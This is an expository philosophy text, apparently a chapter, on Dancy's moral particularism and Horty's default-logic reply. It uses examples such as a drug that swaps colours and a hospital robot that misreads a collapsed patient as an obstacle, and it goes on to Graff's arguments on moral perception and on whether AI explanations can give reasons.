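If you borrow a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to her. But suppose you find out that she stole it from the library. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks you now have no reason at all to give it back to her. On his view, the fact that you borrowed it from her no longer counts, rather than being outweighed by the library's claim. Other considerations can switch from counting for an action to counting against it. The pleasure people would get from a joke is usually a reason to tell it, but if they would be enjoying somebody's humiliation, their pleasure is a reason not to.

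*Holism* about reasons is the view that whether a consideration is a reason, and what it is a reason for, can depend on the rest of the situation. Dancy's argument from holism to particularism goes roughly like this:

1. A moral principle says that some feature always counts in the same direction.
2. Any feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against the act, in another.
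3. So no moral principle is true.

The argument is aimed at W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties as well as at crude rules such as "never break a promise". Ross, who introduced the idea of such duties, thought that a promise always counts for something, even when other duties outweigh it, and Dancy denies this.

A few examples can't establish the second premise, which is about every feature. Cruelty, for example, may always count against an act. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity discusses *weak particularism*, on which some considerations vary in this way and others do not. If that is right, there could still be true principles about the ones that don't vary. Horty goes further by accepting holism and rejecting the first premise.

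### The thing that looks red

Dancy also illustrates holism with an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same look is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

Horty can treat this case like a moral one, because his theory defines reasons for belief and reasons for action in the same way. Let W contain "looks red" and "not (red and blue)", and let the defaults be

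δ₁: looks red → red

δ₂: looks red and drug → blue

δ₃: drug → Out(δ₁)

where Out(δ₁) removes δ₁ from consideration, as in the example of the examiner and his friend. If you have not taken the drug, only δ₁ is triggered. The proper scenario is {δ₁}, so you conclude that the thing is red, and "looks red" is your reason.

Adding "drug" to the facts triggers δ₂ and δ₃, and δ₃ removes δ₁. The proper scenario is now {δ₂, δ₃}, so you conclude that the thing is blue. Only the premise of a triggered default is a reason, so "looks red" is no longer a reason to believe that the thing is red.

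The three defaults are the same in both cases, and they are general, since none of them mentions a particular object or occasion. Only the facts have changed. A rule can therefore be general even if its premise does not always count in favour of its conclusion, so the first premise of Dancy's argument is false if defaults count as principles. (A particularist could protest that a default is not a *true* principle, because it is neither true nor false. But people can follow a set of defaults as a general standard, which is what matters for a machine.)

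This reply depends on the exclusion. If we instead drop δ₃ and rank δ₂ above δ₁, "looks red" is still a reason to believe that the thing is red, though a defeated one. This matches Ross's view that a defeated reason is still a reason.

Even with the exclusion, the example does not quite show a reason changing sides. The reason for "blue" is the longer premise "looks red and drug". For Dancy, the look alone is the reason, and the drug is a background condition that makes it one. A designer can represent this too, with five defaults:

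δ₁: looks red → red

δ₂: looks red → blue

δ₃: drug → Out(δ₁)

δ₄: ⊤ → Out(δ₂)

δ₅: drug → Out(δ₄)

| | Defaults removed | Proper scenario | "Looks red" is a reason to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | δ₂ | {δ₁, δ₄} | red |
| Drug | δ₁, δ₄ | {δ₂, δ₃, δ₅} | blue |

General defaults can therefore represent a complete reversal. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge made the same point without default logic. "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is sadistic" is a principle, even though it makes pleasure a reason in only some cases.

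### What particularists can answer

Nair describes the debate about particularism as roughly about whether there can be a systematic general theory of what we ought to do. Horty's reply shows that holism does not rule out such a theory, but not that there is one. Philosophers disagree about how much a formal model can contribute here. Some think that a deontic logic should be neutral between ethical theories, so a conflict with any of them counts against the logic. Nair rejects this and holds that logic and ethics should be judged by the same evidence, with neither taking priority. On that view, a default theory that handled a large part of morality would be evidence against particularism, but a theory of five defaults about colours provides little.

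Particularists can reply that the exceptions never end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports their view that exceptions to principles are common and that exceptions to exceptions are not unusual. The drug may have worn off, or you may have taken an antidote, or the antidote may have been too old to work. Horty's theory can accommodate each of these with another default, but nothing guarantees that the list will be complete. Richard Holton, who contributed to the same symposium as Cullity, defends a version of this view, which he calls principled particularism. He accepts that moral principles can be true but denies that any finite set of them is enough.

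Suppose the right verdict depends only on twenty yes-or-no facts. However holistic the reasons are, a machine's designers could write one default for each of the roughly one million possible situations, and no default would need an exception. So if no finite list of defaults is enough, no finite list can include all the facts that can matter.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes supervising AI agents by setting out in advance what they should be sensitive to. It assumes that reasons are holistic. In one of its examples, the fact that somebody forwarded a manuscript may be a reason in one course of events and defeat a reason in another. It infers that nobody could codify all the relevant considerations, but that doesn't follow from holism alone, as the colour example shows. Its practical recommendation, to give the agent defaults with exceptions and not treat them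 as a closed set of rules, is still sensible as long as nobody knows whether the list is complete.

Horty's reply does not affect the cautious form of particularism, which holds that principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. Most people speak grammatically without consulting a grammar book, and the existence of a good grammar book does not show that they must be using one. But a machine that reasons with defaults does need principles. This matters only if the machine misses something by relying on its list of defaults.

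### Seeing what matters

Suppose a hospital robot that delivers drugs has the default "obstacle ahead → go around it". A patient has collapsed in the corridor, and the robot's vision system reports an obstacle. The robot goes around the patient and delivers the drugs on time. It has reasoned correctly from the facts it had and followed every norm they triggered.

The designers could add "person collapsed → call for help" and rank it above everything else, but this is useful only if the vision system can tell a collapsed patient from a visitor looking for a contact lens. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, distinguishes working out which features people ought to be sensitive to from perceiving those features in a particular situation. Adding a default helps with the first task.

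Graff's dissertation uses the second task to argue that we cannot trust AI systems to act well across a wide range of situations. The argument has three steps:

1. To act well in a wide range of situations, a system has to respond to whatever is morally relevant in them.
2. People do this with a skill for seeing what is relevant, which nobody has codified.
3. AI systems lack this skill.

The first premise is hard to deny, because Graff only requires the system to be "functionally moral", which means that it responds to the right features. It doesn't have to understand morality or have reasons of its own.

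Tsu's criticism of Barbara Herman gives the second premise some support. Herman proposes that people perceive what is morally relevant with the help of rules of moral salience, and Tsu argues that such rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for moral perception. The difficulty becomes clear when designers try to write the rules as defaults. "Lying still and not responding → collapsed" might help the robot, but something has to supply "not responding". A default for that needs another premise, and eventually the designers reach the camera's output, for which nobody can write rules by hand.

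The third premise doesn't follow from the second. Nobody has codified how people recognise faces either, but programs have learned to recognise them from examples. Delphi likewise learned to predict people's moral judgments without written principles. So the argument needs a further reason to think that learning can't supply the skill.

Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that practical wisdom, as Aristotle understood it, is based neither on rules nor on generalisation, so a system that generalises from examples doesn't have it. However, they say this is true by definition. The argument may show that a machine can't be virtuous in Aristotle's sense, but a machine without that virtue could still notice a collapsed patient.

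But Graff's conclusion is about trust, and a weaker premise may be enough to support it. Delphi had systematic biases despite its high average accuracy. Good results on familiar cases are weak evidence of good results on unusual ones, which are where people rely on the skill. This is a reason for caution until somebody has tested a system on unusual cases, but it doesn't show that every future system will fail.

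Graff accepts that functionally moral systems may be feasible in limited domains, and he developed numeric default logic partly for them. The chapter with the example of Tom the spy recommended microworlds for a similar reason. In a small domain, designers can list the relevant facts and train a vision system to detect each of them. The hospital corridor was supposed to be such a domain, but the patient collapsed there. A machine limited to a domain also has to detect when something from outside has entered it, which requires some of the skill that the limit was meant to make unnecessary.

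### What a default reasoner does with a gap

In Dancy's example, you know that you have taken the drug. If somebody had slipped it into your coffee without your knowledge, "drug" would be missing from your facts. You would then apply δ₁ and conclude that the thing was red, without making any mistake in your default reasoning.

A default applies unless the reasoner has noticed an exception. The lecturer can therefore set off for his bus without first ruling out a strike, but if there is a strike he hasn't noticed, the default will mislead him. A classical conditional that listed the strike as an exception could not mislead him this way, because he could not apply it until he had established that there was no strike. Default theories therefore depend more on perception than classical ones do, at least for exceptions that the designers have listed.

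Designers can reduce the danger by moving a condition from the justification of a default to its prerequisite. In Reiter's notation, the robot's norm about delivering drugs might be

instruction : not wrong patient / deliver

This lets the robot deliver a drug if it has no information that the patient is the wrong one. The alternative is

instruction and identity confirmed : deliver / deliver

Now the robot has to establish who the patient is before it can apply the norm. That is a sensible way to guard against a few dangerous errors, but if the designers required a check for every possible exception, the robot would be as stuck as the lecturer on the phone. Such checks also do not cover exceptions the designers have not thought of.

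### Whose reasons are they?

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applies Horty's definition of a reason to its artificial agent. Under this definition, the robot on the bridge has a reason to rescue somebody as soon as "person drowning" triggers the default. Graff, however, denies that AI systems have moral reasons now or will have them in the foreseeable future.

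Joris Graff considers the main philosophical accounts of reasons and finds that none convincingly settles whether AI systems can have moral reasons. He proposes an account based on Wittgenstein, on which having moral reasons requires taking part in a shared "form of life". Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains the idea in terms of a moral community, whose members learn from one another and hold one another responsible. AI systems do not fully belong to such a community.

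The robot childminder learns from the parents' decisions and they correct it, but it doesn't hold them responsible for anything and has nothing to lose if they blame it. It is harder to say whether having reasons requires full membership. Someone who thinks that a reason is simply a fact that favours an act will not accept that it does.

Graff can consistently deny that machines have reasons and still use Horty's idea that the premises of defaults *model* reasons, just as a tax program can contain the whole tax code without owing any tax. Designers of default theories don't need machines to have reasons either, as long as the machines do what they should. But designers need to be careful that a machine's explanations of its actions don't imply that it has reasons.

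In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025), Graff argues that it is a mistake to explain the output of a black-box model, a learned system whose inner workings people can't follow, by giving the model's reasons. He considers two families of views about what such an explanation would be:

- On *causal or dispositional* views, it cites states of the decision-maker that produced the decision. But somebody who acts for a reason also treats it as counting in favour of the act, and it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude.
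- On *interpretative* views, it shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must then be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought this worth doing, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models do not meet these conditions.

Graff concludes that causal explanations are more suitable, and that talk of reasons may lead people to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

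His opponents think that such talk is useful. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli draws on Daniel Dennett's idea that we can interpret a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Zerilli points out that people generally give reasons in these terms even for high-stakes official decisions. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that a person who disagrees with a system's recommendation and has to decide whether to follow it can be responsible for the decision only if an explanation of the recommendation is available. They argue that an explanation in terms of reasons is especially suitable.

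A default theory is not a black box, so Graff's argument doesn't apply to it directly. Take the program that advised on Mrs A, the patient who might have been bleeding. If her doctor asks why he ought to treat her, the program can answer that she will die otherwise. This is accurate, because that conclusion triggered the rule about treatment. If he then asks why her death matters, the program can't answer, so it fails Graff's interpretative test. It could avoid this by saying "according to the norms I was given, the danger of death is a reason to treat her". That is true even if the program has no reasons of its own, and the doctor can still agree or disagree with it.

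*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* raises the further worry that people tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give for a decision, while explanations of black-box models create no such commitment. A default theory does better here because the program will apply the same rule to the next patient unless someone changes the theory or another rule interferes.

However, this covers only the reasoning that starts from the facts. If a neural network supplied "not in her right mind" after analysing Mrs A's speech, the program can cite that label but can't explain it. The explanation looks complete to the doctor, but he can't inspect how the network chose the label, which is the step he would most want to question.

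### Defaults, or any written norm?

Putting the ought operator back doesn't help with any of this. The robot in the corridor would still go around the patient if its rule were "obstacle ahead → O(go around it)". Input/output logic and weighted default graphs also take their facts as given. Any encoding that starts from a list of labelled facts may omit something important from that list. Defaults are special only in that they still apply when an exception goes unnoticed, and the encoding with an explicit ought operator shares this feature because it uses defaults too.

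A system that learns directly from raw examples has no fixed list of facts, so it might pick up on features that nobody thought to name. But a form of the objection still applies to it. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) argues that values are plural, sometimes incompatible and sometimes impossible to measure against one another, which makes it difficult for any AI system to model a normative domain comprehensively. If moral truths don't form a neat system, a learner can't safely fill the gaps in its examples by assuming that they do.

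Designers can also leave a written list open to additions. The childminder adds to its ranking whenever a parent decides a new case. The programme for Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) includes a talk by Henry Prakken on how formalisms from AI and law can combine rules, balancing and particularist approaches. Somebody still has to notice what such a system has missed, which is easier with a written list than with a network trained on raw examples. When the robot drives around a collapsed patient, an engineer can read its facts and find that it had recorded "obstacle" instead of "person collapsed".
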